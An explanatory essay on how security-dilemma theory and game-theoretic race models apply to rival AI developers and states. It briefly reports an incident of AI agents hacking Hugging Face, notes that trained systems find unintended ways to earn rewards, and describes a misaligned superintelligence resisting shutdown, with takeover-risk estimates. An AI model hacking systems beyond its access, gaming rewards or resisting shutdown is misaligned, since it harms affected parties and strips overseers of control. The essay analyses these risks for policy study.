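# The security dilemma and misperception of intent between rival AI developers

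## What is a security dilemma, and when are AI developers in one?

A security dilemma exists when the steps one party takes to protect itself make others less safe. The idea comes from the study of international politics, where scholars use it to explain how countries that mean each other no harm can still end up in an arms race or a war. Some writers now apply it to the companies and governments that build the most capable AI systems. Whether it fits them matters in practice, because a conflict caused by fear calls for nearly the opposite response from a conflict with someone who means harm.

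### Where the idea comes from

The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He described groups that live alongside each other without a common government. Each group worries that another will attack or dominate it, so it gathers power. Its neighbours then feel less secure and prepare for the worst, which gives the first group more reason to worry. No group ever feels entirely secure, so there is no natural point at which they stop gathering power.

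The British historian Herbert Butterfield reached much the same idea in his 1950 article *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*. He observed that people in the middle of a war see only the enemy's sins, while historians writing long afterwards often find that each side was half in the right and that a "terrible predicament" had set them at cross-purposes. Herz and Butterfield differed over where the fear comes from. According to *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* (Booth and Wheeler, 2008), Herz thought that fear produced a structure of conflict between groups, whereas Butterfield thought that fear grew out of people's inability to grasp that their own peaceful motives could look threatening to someone else. Butterfield saw no way out of this and traced it, according to QOSHE's *Butterfield and the Tragedy of Politics* (2026), to the universal sinfulness of human beings.

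The definition in the opening sentence is the standard one, from Robert Jervis. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) explained it by contrast with ordinary life. A householder can put bars on the windows, avoid dark streets or move to a safer neighbourhood without alarming anyone except criminals. States rarely have such harmless options. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy of that size could also raid another country's coast, cut off its trade and isolate its colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, complained that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas "no naval victory could bring us any nearer to Berlin". Jervis calls this half correct. The German navy was directed against Britain, but the Germans knew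 that their trade and colonies were already vulnerable to the British fleet, whatever Britain intended.

### What has to be true

The naval case meets all the conditions for a security dilemma. One is that no authority can make and enforce law among the parties. Without such an authority, a promise to disarm holds only while those in power are willing to keep it, and that may not last because leaders change their minds and cannot bind their successors. A state that is content today may want more in ten years, and its neighbours have to plan for that too.

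Another condition is uncertainty about intent, which Booth and Wheeler trace to two sources. The first is that weapons are ambiguous, since even a shield helps an attacker who also carries a sword. Russian and Chinese planners have read American missile defences this way, although Washington under George W. Bush presented them as protection against Iran and North Korea. The second is that nobody can fully know another person's mind, least of all that of a foreign official whose government keeps secrets and sometimes lies. Leaders must therefore judge whether the other side's preparations are defensive, and then choose whether to signal reassurance or resolve. In Booth and Wheeler's usage, a leader who has concluded, rightly or wrongly, that the rival is a definite threat no longer faces a security dilemma, only a strategic challenge.

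The dilemma arises only when protecting oneself also threatens others, as the navy did. If everyone could stay safe with measures like bars on the windows, uncertainty would do little damage. The severity of the dilemma depends a good deal on how much a party stands to lose by waiting. After the Napoleonic Wars Britain, an island with stable politics, could ignore small disturbances on the Continent and act once an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria had strong powers all around it and would be in grave danger if it waited that long, so it claimed a right to interfere early in its neighbours' affairs. Jervis judges the dilemma acute for Austria and its neighbours but not for Britain, although both lived under the same anarchy.

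Scholars still disagree about how far that variation allows states to avoid competing. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, finds that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, defends Jervis's view that anarchy is constant but the dilemma's severity varies with the relative ease of attack and defence, and with how well outsiders can tell one from the other. If Rosato is right, rivalry between the United States and China over a technology with military uses is nearly inevitable, and good diplomacy can only soften it. Glaser's position leaves more scope for reducing that rivalry. Rosato's finding is about great powers, however, so applying it to companies would need further argument.

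### Reassure or stand firm?

In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis set out two accounts of how conflicts begin. MIT OpenCourseWare's course notes *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* summarize both.

In the spiral model, one side punishes or threatens the other, believing this will improve its behaviour. The other side gets frightened or angry and becomes more hostile. The first side decides that it was too mild and punishes harder, and a minor quarrel becomes a major one. In the deterrence model, one side makes the fatal mistake of conceding something in the hope of satisfying the other, which takes this for weakness and demands more. When the conceding side finally refuses, the aggressor does not believe it will hold firm, goes too far and triggers a war.

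Both models therefore rest on misperception, but they imply opposite policies. Concessions are safer with a frightened rival and threats make matters worse, while the reverse is true with an aggressor. Sometimes either approach works, and sometimes neither does, but the choice matters most when one helps and the other does harm. In those cases, a policy's success depends on judging correctly which kind of rival it is aimed at.

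Governments have misjudged their rivals in both ways. In 1949 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told a Senate committee that the new NATO treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression, and that any nation that thought the treaty was directed against it should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." For Jervis, the exchange shows how a spiral starts. Someone who is sure that his own arms are defensive, and that the rival knows this, will treat the rival's alarm as an admission of aggressive intent. British leaders in the 1930s made the opposite error. Partly because of what they believed about the causes of the First World War, they thought Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances. Their policy would have suited a Germany that was acting out of fear, but with the Germany they actually faced, it "helped destroy Europe".

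The MIT notes suggest that leaders work out which case they face by asking whether the rival has larger aims than it admits to, and whether it knows that it has them. A conscious aggressor reads any concession as weakness, but one that sincerely thinks it is the injured party may respond better to conciliation. The rival's strength also matters, because a strong rival is more likely to attribute a concession to its own threats than to the justice of its claims. The kind of concession matters too, because some assets are cumulative, meaning that whoever receives them can then take what was previously out of reach. Advanced computer chips, which developers use to train AI, appear to be cumulative, which is one reason why conceding them is riskier than making a conciliatory statement.

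The political scientist Barry Posen wrote in 1993 that states "must assume the worst because the worst is possible", a line that Booth and Wheeler quote. Glaser regards this inference from uncertainty as a logical error. If a frightened state and an aggressive one would both buy the same weapons, the purchase is no evidence of which kind of state the buyer is, and observers should not change their beliefs about its motives. Assuming the worst also leads to needlessly provocative policies. Glaser has the stronger argument about what to believe, but Posen's worry still matters for what states should do, since a small chance of a hostile rival can justify expensive precautions if the harm would be great enough.

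Rivals can also have mixed motives. A security seeker is a party that prefers mutual restraint to gaining an advantage over a restrained rival. Glaser calls states "greedy" when they want to expand for reasons other than safety, and adds that such states may also seek safety. Another scholar, Randall Schweller, holds that there is no security dilemma where a greedy state exists. That seems too simple, because a rival can be both ambitious and afraid. Such a rival is the hardest to handle, since firmness adds to its fear and concessions encourage its ambition.

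### AI developers and what they fear

AI developers are the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and the states that back or direct those companies. Leading American companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and leading Chinese ones include DeepSeek and Alibaba. The most important states are the United States and China. Frontier work is the building, studying or securing of AI systems at or near the highest capability yet reached. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that roughly matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at those tasks.

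Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Developers train systems partly by rewarding behaviour they like, but the reward depends on what a system does, not why it does it, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn rewards. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could do people great harm without being hostile to them, and would have strong reasons to stop anyone switching it off.

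Some people expect whoever builds superintelligence first to gain an enormous advantage. AI that is good at AI research could help build better AI, which could then do the same, so a small lead might grow very quickly. The leader might then be able to neutralise a rival's nuclear deterrent by locating its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by building a missile defence that lets nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon, among others, doubts that the rival's countermeasures would fail so completely.

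That expectation leads to fear of domination, which puts a developer in Austria's position. If a rival's lead could become irreversible within months, a developer that waits for clear proof of hostile intent may wait too long.

A developer may also fear that a rival will cause an accident. The naval example has little like this, since Britain did not worry that Germany would lose control of its fleet. An AI developer with excellent intentions can still lose control of its system and harm people outside the company. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in which AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The risk of accidents complicates the usual remedy for a security dilemma, which is reassurance about intent. Learning that a rival is peaceful can ease a developer's fear of attack, but to stop fearing an accident it must also believe that the rival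 is competent and careful. Even developers who are all trying to be responsible may disagree about what is safe.

Companies also fear commercial defeat, though this fear is the least like a security problem. A firm that wins customers usually means to take them from its competitors, so competitors who object haven't misread its intent. The fear still adds pressure, and a company that believes it is more careful than its rivals has a reason beyond its shareholders' interests to dread falling behind.

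Steps that developers take against these dangers can alarm others, as the British navy did. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build a healthy lead in AI, partly so that it could use some of that lead to make the technology safe. From Beijing, this looks like an American bid for superintelligence, accompanied by a promise to work on safety. AI that strengthens a country's cyber defences can also help it break into other countries' systems. A laboratory that protects its research from theft also makes it harder for outsiders to see what it is building. Even securing supplies can look aggressive. Jervis attributes part of Japan's drive into China and Southeast Asia to its search for resources it could rely on in wartime. A large share of the world's advanced chips now comes from Taiwan, whose status China disputes, so steps by either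 China or the United States to guarantee its own access involve that dispute.

### Companies have governments above them

The conditions for a security dilemma plausibly all hold between the United States and China. No court can compel either country to keep a promise about AI, each has reason to doubt the other's aims, and much of what one does to protect itself would worry the other.

Two companies in the same country differ from the rivals Herz and Jervis describe because they have, or could have, an authority above them. Courts can enforce their contracts, and their government can inspect both, punish sabotage and set safety rules that neither may undercut, so a cautious firm need not rely on its competitor's goodwill. Where there are few rules, companies may still behave as if no such authority existed, but the lack of rules is then partly the government's choice.

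Foreign pressure affects that choice. Rendall and colleagues note that regulation can sometimes halt a race to the bottom on safety, but that this is difficult beyond the borders of a sovereign state. They also note that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of losing ground to competitors. A dilemma between states can therefore keep a government from ending a dilemma among its own companies. An American firm and a Chinese firm have no common government to appeal to.

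### Preventive and preemptive attack

Fear can also lead to two kinds of attack that are easy to confuse. A preemptive attack is meant to head off a strike that the attacker believes is imminent. In *Military Power and the Causes of War*, Van Evera gives Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt as an example. He attributes the danger to first-strike advantage, because when striking first gives an advantage, each side has reason to suspect that the other is about to strike. A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from growing stronger later, even if the rival has no plan to strike now.

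A state that hacked or bombed a rival's data centres to keep it from reaching superintelligence would be acting preventively. If it launched the same attack because it believed the rival's AI-driven cyberattack was hours away, it would be acting preemptively. Convincing evidence that no strike is coming removes the motive for preemption, but it does little to reassure a state considering a preventive attack, which is worried about what the rival will be able to do in a few years and who will be in charge of it by then.

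## How can developers who want only safety end up racing?

Two developers can end up racing even though each would prefer that neither did. Game theory provides a way to calculate how much mistrust this takes, which depends on what each developer expects to gain by getting ahead and lose by falling behind.

### The price of holding back

The standard model turns Jervis's spiral into a game with two players. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, give each player a peaceful action and an aggressive one. For AI developers, the peaceful action is restraint, meaning a pace that leaves time for safety work. The aggressive action is racing, meaning cutting that work to get ahead. A security seeker's payoffs look like this:

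| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 1 | −l |
| **Race** | g | 0 |

The letter g stands for the first-strike advantage, which is always below 1 for a security seeker. The letter l stands for the loss from holding back while the rival races, and it is positive. Only the comparisons between the numbers matter. A hostile rival races whatever the other side does.

Let m be mistrust, the probability that the rival is hostile, and suppose for now that a benign rival (another security seeker) would hold back. Restraint then pays 1 with probability 1 − m and −l with probability m. Racing pays g with probability 1 − m and nothing otherwise. Restraint is worthwhile if (1 − m) − ml is at least (1 − m)g, which rearranges to:

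m ≤ (1 − g) / (1 − g + l)

A developer loses 1 − g by racing against a benign rival and l by holding back against a hostile one. The threshold is the first loss divided by the sum of the two, (1 − g)/(1 − g + l), so it falls when g or l rises.

| g | l | Highest mistrust at which restraint pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.05 |

People who expect the first superintelligence to bring a permanent advantage implicitly assume that both g and l are high. In the bottom row, a security seeker races if it sees a one-in-twenty chance that its rival is hostile.

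Peace also needs trust on both sides. Suppose everyone knows that developer A is benign, but A's mistrust of B is above the threshold. A will race, and B will race too because it expects A to. Low mistrust on both sides makes peace possible but does not guarantee it. If each security seeker expects the other to race, racing is the best reply for both, however little they suspect each other of hostility.

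The situation often improves if one developer moves first and the other can observe that move before responding. The second developer then always answers racing with racing, so the first mover cannot exploit a restrained rival and g no longer affects its decision. With l at 0.5 and perfect observation, the first mover's threshold would be 0.67 instead of 0.50. If the second developer mistakes restraint for racing a fifth of the time, the threshold is 0.58. If it makes that mistake more than a third of the time, moving in turn no longer has an advantage.

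### What a build-up tells a rival

A developer learns about its rival mostly from what the rival builds. Suppose g and l are both 0.5, so that the threshold is 0.5, and the developer starts with mistrust of 0.2. The rival then orders an enormous new data centre. Suppose also that nine in ten hostile developers would do this, and so would eight in ten benign ones, because they need computing power too. By Bayes' rule, mistrust rises to (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8), or about 0.22. The developer is slightly more worried but still holds back, because its mistrust is below the threshold.

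Another observer sees the same data centre but believes that only two in ten benign developers would build one. It puts the probability that the rival is not benign at 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.16), or 0.53, and it races. The rival behaved identically in both cases. The second observer crossed the threshold because it was wrong about how peaceful developers normally behave, and better intelligence about the data centre would not have corrected that mistake.

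Psychological bias can produce such errors, but fear can also grow without bias. Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, modelled an arms race between states that reason correctly from what they know, and found that build-ups can still make them more afraid of each other. The accurate observer above showed this on a small scale when its mistrust rose. Glaser's argument that a purchase is no evidence of motive holds only if frightened and aggressive parties are equally likely to make it. With the slight difference assumed here, one data centre barely changes an accurate observer's mistrust, but twelve independent build-ups of the same kind would raise it past 0.5.

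The states Kydd describes are uncertain about both what a rival wants and what it believes about them. The second uncertainty matters because a rival's build-up may be self-defence if the rival is afraid, but looks like ambition if it has no reason to fear them. Acheson put nations that felt threatened by NATO among those with no reason to fear.

### Fear of the other's fear

So far the benign rival has held back, but it may race if it is frightened. Suppose mistrust is still 0.2 and the threshold is still 0.5, but there is a 40 percent chance that a benign rival is too nervous to hold back. The total chance of facing a racer is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.52, and restraint is no longer the better choice. Most of that total, 0.32, comes from the benign rival's fear. If the rival reasons the same way, it becomes more likely to race, which makes the first developer's nervousness more reasonable.

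Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational players could fall victim to this compounding, which he called a "multiplier" effect. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, worked out how far this effect can go. In their model, players vary continuously in how eager they are to arm, and each player knows only its own eagerness.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that there is a 1 percent chance that a developer is the kind that always races, and a further 2 percent chance that it is nervous enough to race if it sees a 1 percent risk of its rival racing. Its rival then faces a 3 percent risk. If there is another 4 percent chance that the developer would race at a 3 percent risk, the rival's risk rises to 7 percent, and so on. Baliga and Sjöström found conditions under which this process is certain to end in an arms race, even though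 each side thinks it extremely unlikely that the other is truly aggressive.

The contagion spreads only if there could plausibly be a developer at every level of nervousness. A gap between levels stops it, which is why Kydd's model, with a few distinct types of state, has no such effect when greedy states are rare. Baliga and Sjöström's condition amounts to wide uncertainty about the rival's payoffs. That seems to fit AI, where estimates of both the prize and the danger vary enormously. But a handful of developers whose leaders often speak in public may know each other better than the model's players do.

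### How one misreading can last

A single misreading need not matter much if both sides can find out about it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show this in a repeated game where the players take turns moving first. When both sides can see how an act was read, a developer whose restraint was mistaken for racing knows why its rival has turned aggressive. It therefore doesn't conclude that the rival is hostile, and it keeps holding back until the rival reads it correctly. In this version, two security seekers eventually settle into peace with probability 1.

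The result changes completely when neither side knows how the other has read its actions. In this example, A and B are both security seekers, with the same payoffs as before, mistrust of 0.2 and a one-in-twenty chance that either mistakes the other's restraint for racing.

1. A holds back, and B misreads this as racing. Because restraint so rarely looks like racing, hostility seems the likelier explanation, and B's mistrust of A jumps to 0.83.
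2. It is B's turn to move first, and B races. A sees this but does not know the reason. B may be hostile, B may have misread A earlier, or A may be misreading B now. Allowing for both kinds of error, A's mistrust of B is 0.72.
3. A moves first again. It would risk restraint only if its mistrust were below about 0.65, so it races. B expected this from a hostile rival and from a frightened one, learns nothing, and races in its turn.

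Neither side ever holds back again. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call this a conflict trap, and they attribute it to both misperception, because B misread an act, and misunderstanding, because A could not tell that B had misread it. They cite tensions over Taiwan as a real case in which each side interprets events privately. When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island, most Americans thought the trip was consistent with the status quo, while China saw it as a significant escalation.

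The trap depends on the strong simplification that players care only about the current round. A developer that looked further ahead might hold back once as a test, since learning that its rival is benign would help it in every later round. Real developers can also ask what the other side saw, although they may not believe the answer.

### Are tragic spirals rare?

Kydd reached a more reassuring conclusion in a 2005 book. Acemoglu and Wolitzky quote his finding that tragic spirals between security seekers are likely to be "a small proportion of observed conflicts, especially as information improves". Security seekers with decent information mostly come to trust each other, so when a conflict does break out, at least one side is probably hostile.

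The trap example partly supports this. If each developer has a 0.2 chance of being hostile, 36 percent of pairs include at least one hostile member and end up in conflict. The other 64 percent are pairs of security seekers, of which one in twenty falls into the trap. So only about 8 percent of lasting conflicts are tragic. But this assumes the developers' fears are accurate. If just one developer in fifty is hostile while each still fears that one in five is, more than half of lasting conflicts are tragic. Whether Kydd is right about AI therefore depends on how many developers would race regardless, and nobody has a good way to count them.

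Acemoglu and Wolitzky dispute the idea that better information makes tragedy disappear. In another version of the repeated game, each side remembers only the other's latest act. A misreading still starts a quarrel, but the quarrel eventually ends. After enough rounds, both sides realise that an accident had many chances to start the fighting, so the fighting is little evidence of the other's character, and one of them tries restraint. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2012) used this mechanism in *Cycles of Distrust* to explain why long conflicts often stop suddenly. Their later chapter applies it to Colombia, where Liberals and Conservatives fought a series of civil wars from 1851 until hard-line leaders agreed to share power in 1957.

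Making misreadings rarer does not help much here, because a rare misreading is more convincing when it happens. With the payoffs used above and a misreading rate of one in a hundred, the parties can go up to 14 rounds before one of them tries restraint again. At a rate of one in a thousand, the wait can reach 134 rounds. Two security seekers spend 6 or 7 percent of their time in conflict at either rate.

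AI developers probably don't have such short memories. Governments change hands and may forget how a quarrel began, but the people running the leading companies have often known each other for years. The version with full memory probably fits them better, and in that version fewer misreadings mean fewer traps. But a quarrel that would end after many rounds could still outlast the race if the race takes only a few.

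### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

All of this assumes that g is below 1, which makes the game a stag hunt. The name comes from Rousseau's story of two hunters who can catch a stag only if both go after it, though either can catch a hare alone. If g is above 1, a developer does best by racing whether or not its rival races, so trust is irrelevant. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing but neither will choose restraint. Baliga and Sjöström, in *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, describe the prisoner's dilemma as a degenerate stag hunt in which extreme hostility has made war the best choice whatever the other side does.

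Many people assume that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that any arms control agreement would be very unstable in a tight race, because the incentive to break it and reach superintelligence first would be too great. Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety camp, argued in 2026 that the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails. Ash's reason was that a country can build a nuclear weapon without using it, but building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act, so a side that holds back has nothing to retaliate with.

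*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) for the research organisation RAND, finds that the race is a prisoner's dilemma only under some conditions. In its model, two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Whoever builds AGI first gets A, and the other gets the smaller amount B. Each country has an even chance of winning if both choose the same pace, but if only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for the added risk of catastrophe. A country that accelerates while its rival keeps to the baseline therefore gains an expected (0.5 − x)(A − B) but loses c. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if that gain is larger than c, and in a stag hunt if it is smaller.

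If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, the gain is 20. A shared cost of 15 then produces a prisoner's dilemma, and a cost of 40 produces a stag hunt. Abraham and colleagues leave out mistrust because they assume that both countries have the same information, but it is easy to add. Rescaling their payoffs to match the table at the start of this section makes g and l both equal to the gain divided by the cost. The highest tolerable mistrust is then 1 minus that ratio, or 0.5 for a gain of 20 and a cost of 40.

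*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) uses a similar model but reaches the opposite conclusion. Winning the race is worth W and losing it is worth −W. If the winner loses control of its AI, which happens with probability q, everyone suffers a loss D. Building alone beats mutual restraint only if (1 − q)W is greater than qD, so the game becomes a stag hunt once q passes W / (W + D). Ash had said that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". In the essay's model, that is true only if doom is no worse than victory is good. If doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. The essay cites Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk, who have both put the danger of an AI takeover at 10 percent or more.

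RAND's researchers and the essay largely agree on the structure of the game. Both weigh the gain from going first against a harm that everyone shares. They differ on how large the gain and the harm are, and on this the essay's case is weaker than its title implies. One reader commented that the benefit of winning could equal or exceed the harm of doom, and that a leader who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing might have a personal reason to hurry. Time published a related point about companies: whether Meta beats Microsoft may not matter much to most people, but it may matter a great deal to the researchers and investors involved. The game depends on how the people in charge see the payoffs, which may differ from how the public would see them.

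Developers who are only just in a stag hunt can still end up racing, because restraint can survive little mistrust. If doom is still nine times as bad as victory is good, restraint can survive no mistrust at a 10 percent chance of doom. At 12 percent it survives mistrust of up to 0.19, so two developers with mistrust of 0.2 would still race. At 20 percent the limit rises to 0.56. The essay accepts that verification and assurance are the hard part of any agreement, and these figures suggest how hard they could be.

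Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that choose a pace and keep to it until AGI arrives, collecting smaller returns on the way. In the prisoner's dilemma above, with a gain of 20 and a cost of 15, if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in any given round, restraint holds as long as the slower pace earns at least 0.6 more per round than acceleration. If the chance is 50 percent, the slower pace has to earn at least 5 more. Restraint would therefore get harder to sustain as AGI seemed to get closer. It is also far from clear that going slowly earns more in the meantime, at least for companies selling products to impatient customers.

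The choice of game matters because talking can prevent a race in one but not in the other. Baliga and Sjöström found that when truly aggressive players are rare enough, letting both sides exchange messages before they act can cut the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost nothing, even if nobody can enforce promises. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same messages have no effect. But one side may not know which game it is in until too late. In 1935, for example, Britain signed a naval agreement with Germany that limited the German fleet to 35 percent of the British one, and Hitler had no intention of respecting it.

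### The benign but careless rival

A developer can also have prisoner's dilemma payoffs without wishing anyone harm. If its leaders think the risk of losing control of AI is overblown, they see little shared harm to weigh against the benefits of winning, so they race whatever others do. The model treats them the same as a hostile rival, even if they would use their victory kindly. Mistrust in the threshold is the probability that a rival will race regardless, whether from hostility or from sincere disbelief in the danger.

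Another sort of careless developer prefers mutual restraint and keeps its side of the bargain, but still causes trouble because its testing is poor or it has made an honest mistake about what is safe. An article in Time suggested that AI is less like an arms race than like a crowd on thin ice. Knowing that the others in the crowd are friendly does not reduce the danger.

The payoff model can include this rival by adding k, the harm that others expect from its accidents. Holding back alongside it is now worth 1 − k. A developer that races might get there first and prevent a share s of that harm, which would make racing worth g − (1 − s)k. Racing is better if sk is greater than 1 − g. If g is 0.5, the harm prevented must exceed half the original value of mutual restraint. This condition does not depend on mistrust, so two developers could each be certain of the other's good intentions and still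 race because each believed that it was the careful one.

The weak point in that argument is s. A developer races by cutting safety work, so trying to forestall a rival's system makes its own more dangerous. Unless the developer is so much more competent that its rushed work is safer than its rival's unhurried work, s may be close to zero or negative. Developers are poor judges of this in their own case, and the commercial rewards of racing give them an incentive to judge themselves generously.

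Holding back is sometimes the best response to a careless rival, even one that is racing. RAND's researchers assume that one accelerating country creates all of the shared danger, so a second adds nothing to it and might as well join in. They acknowledge that the game would change if two racers were more dangerous than one. If joining the race added more expected harm than the 20 points it gained in the earlier example, a country would do better to stay at the baseline pace whatever the other did. A reply in the discussion below *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* similarly argues that if the loser's AI could also cause a catastrophe, there is a range of risk in which each side does best to pause whatever the other does.

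Careless rivals also call for a different response than hostile ones. Evidence that a training method is dangerous, or a better test for the danger, could change what a careless developer does, because it also wants to avoid an accident. A hostile developer might use the same information to get ahead faster. Confusing the two is therefore harmful, and it is easy to do from outside because both keep building after others have warned them to stop. A developer that treats a careless rival as an enemy will probably stop sharing safety research with it, which leaves the rival as careless as before and gives it a new reason to hurry.

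## Why does careful frontier work look like a reckless sprint?

An observer learns little about a rival's intent from its new data centre if careful developers would build one too. The same is true of much of what outsiders can see of frontier work, because careful and reckless developers both buy computing power, keep secrets and study dangerous abilities in their own systems. Jervis found that how much this kind of resemblance matters between states depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage.

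### Jervis's four worlds

Jervis used two variables. One is the offence-defence balance, meaning whether it is easier to take territory or to hold it. It covers both the cost of defence (how much a state must spend to cancel out each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces) and the value of striking first with the forces that already exist. The cost mainly affects arms races, while the value of striking first mainly affects whether a crisis turns into a war. The other variable is distinguishability, which for Jervis meant how well an outsider can tell a defensive force from an offensive one. Crossing the two gives four possible worlds:

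| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offence and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous | Security dilemma, but both sides may still find policies that keep them safe |
| **Offence and defence look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible, with some warning | Doubly stable |

In the world Jervis called doubly dangerous, peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors, and attacking is the best way to protect what they have. He expected such a world to have arms races, crises that turn into wars, and quick conquests. He thought that no period fitted this description perfectly, but that Europe before the First World War came close.

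If defence has the advantage but offensive and defensive forces look alike, a state cannot judge its rival's intentions from the kinds of weapons it buys. It can learn something from the quantity, although a frightened state may also build a large arsenal. Arms races tend to level off, because each side can restore its safety by adding less than its rival did. Jervis thought these conditions had held for most of history.

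If attack has the advantage but offensive forces look different from defensive ones, a peaceful state can buy defensive weapons and wait for a warning before doing more. It still has to watch its neighbours closely, and may attack anyway if defence costs too much. Jervis's hypothetical example was two nuclear powers that keep their missiles in submarines when anti-submarine weapons have become very effective.

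In the doubly stable world, peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons, so a state that buys them reveals its aggressive intent. Jervis believed that Europe could have been in this world in the decade before 1914. Trenches and machine guns heavily favoured the defender, but leaders thought the attacker would win quickly and planned accordingly, and this mistake was enough to produce much of the danger.

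The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga did not accept that weapons can be sorted this way. He said that whether a weapon is offensive depends on "which end of it you are looking at". Jervis agreed that many weapons cannot be classified, but some can, such as a fort, which cannot advance on a neighbour's capital. One of his harder cases resembles AI safety research. A state that relies on missile submarines has reason to study anti-submarine warfare to learn whether an enemy could find them, but that research would also help it hunt the enemy's submarines.

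### Where AI falls

*Comparing AI Safety-Capabilities Dilemmas to Jervis' Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, a short forum post, applies the scheme to AI by treating capabilities as offence and safety as defence. The balance then depends on whether organisations gain a greater strategic advantage from investing heavily in capabilities or in safety. Distinguishability depends on whether outsiders can reliably tell which an organisation has chosen. The post places AI in the doubly dangerous world but concedes that the analogy is weak.

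It is weak partly because a fort protects its owner from other people, whereas safety research mostly protects a developer, and everyone else, from the developer's own system. The post also describes a problem that Jervis's soldiers had to a lesser degree. A company can gain recruits, public support and partners by being safe or by only appearing safe, so careless developers have a motive to imitate careful ones.

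Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) argue in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* that AI systems are mostly neutral between attack and defence. They expect attackers to have an edge in many cases, because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than guarding against all of them. But the same system can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another, so there is probably no single offence-defence balance for AI.

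Distinguishability is easier to judge, and offensive and defensive AI capabilities are mostly hard to tell apart. Hickey (2024) points out in *The GPT Dilemma*, an analysis written at OpenAI, that asking whether a country's computing power is offensive or defensive makes little sense, since nobody has decided yet what to do with it. Developers may also repeat the mistake of 1914. If they believe that whoever builds superintelligence first will gain a lasting advantage, they will act as though offense were dominant, whether or not they are right.

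### What an outsider can see

Six activities account for much of what rivals notice about a frontier developer. All six have a careful explanation and a reckless one.

| What outsiders notice | Careful reason | Reckless reason |
|---|---|---|
| Growing computing power | To serve customers, test models and run safety experiments | To train a more powerful model before anyone else can |
| Rapid hiring | To staff safety and security teams | To build faster and deprive rivals of talent |
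| Secrecy and hardened security | To keep thieves from copying a dangerous model | To hide progress, or tests that never happened |
| Internal use of unreleased models | To learn what a model can do before the public gets it | To speed up work on the next model while no outsider can object |
| Safety research on frontier models | Some failures may appear only in the most capable systems | To have a respectable excuse for building them |
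| Searches for software flaws | To let defenders fix flaws before attackers find them | To collect ways of breaking into other people's systems |

Computing power is the easiest of these to see. A large training run uses a great deal of electricity and water and gives off heat, which Hickey suggests satellites and other sensors could detect. The purpose of the computing is much harder to work out, because similar chips serve phones, games and banks. The most useful evidence would be how a developer divides its machines among customers, safety experiments and training new models. Outsiders seldom know this division, and a developer can change it without moving any chips.

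Governments have traditionally judged a rival's purpose in two ways. One is to ask whether a project makes commercial sense. Jervis notes that a new railway alarms the neighbours more if it could carry no profitable traffic. By that standard, an enormous data centre would be alarming if it had no customers, but most frontier developers have plenty. The other way is to ask whether a country has more than it needs. In January 1939, Mussolini told the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and asked what it wanted more weapons for. That was a good question, but the same test is harder to apply to AI because nobody knows how much computing power a developer needs to be safe.

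The job titles a company hires for are even weaker evidence of what it cares about, because a researcher who can make a model follow instructions reliably will also make it a better product. Better evidence would be whether the safety staff can delay a release, and whether they have ever done so when the delay cost the company money.

Careful developers have a strong reason for secrecy. A trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, fit into relatively small files, and Hickey warns that someone could take them without being easily detected. Protecting them need not frighten anyone. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller observes that most measures for protecting AI facilities from attack add little offensive power. A rival should worry more about secrecy over what a model can do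 and how its makers tested it. A developer can lock up its weights and still let outside experts examine its tests. One that conceals both may be hiding recklessness or just protecting trade secrets.

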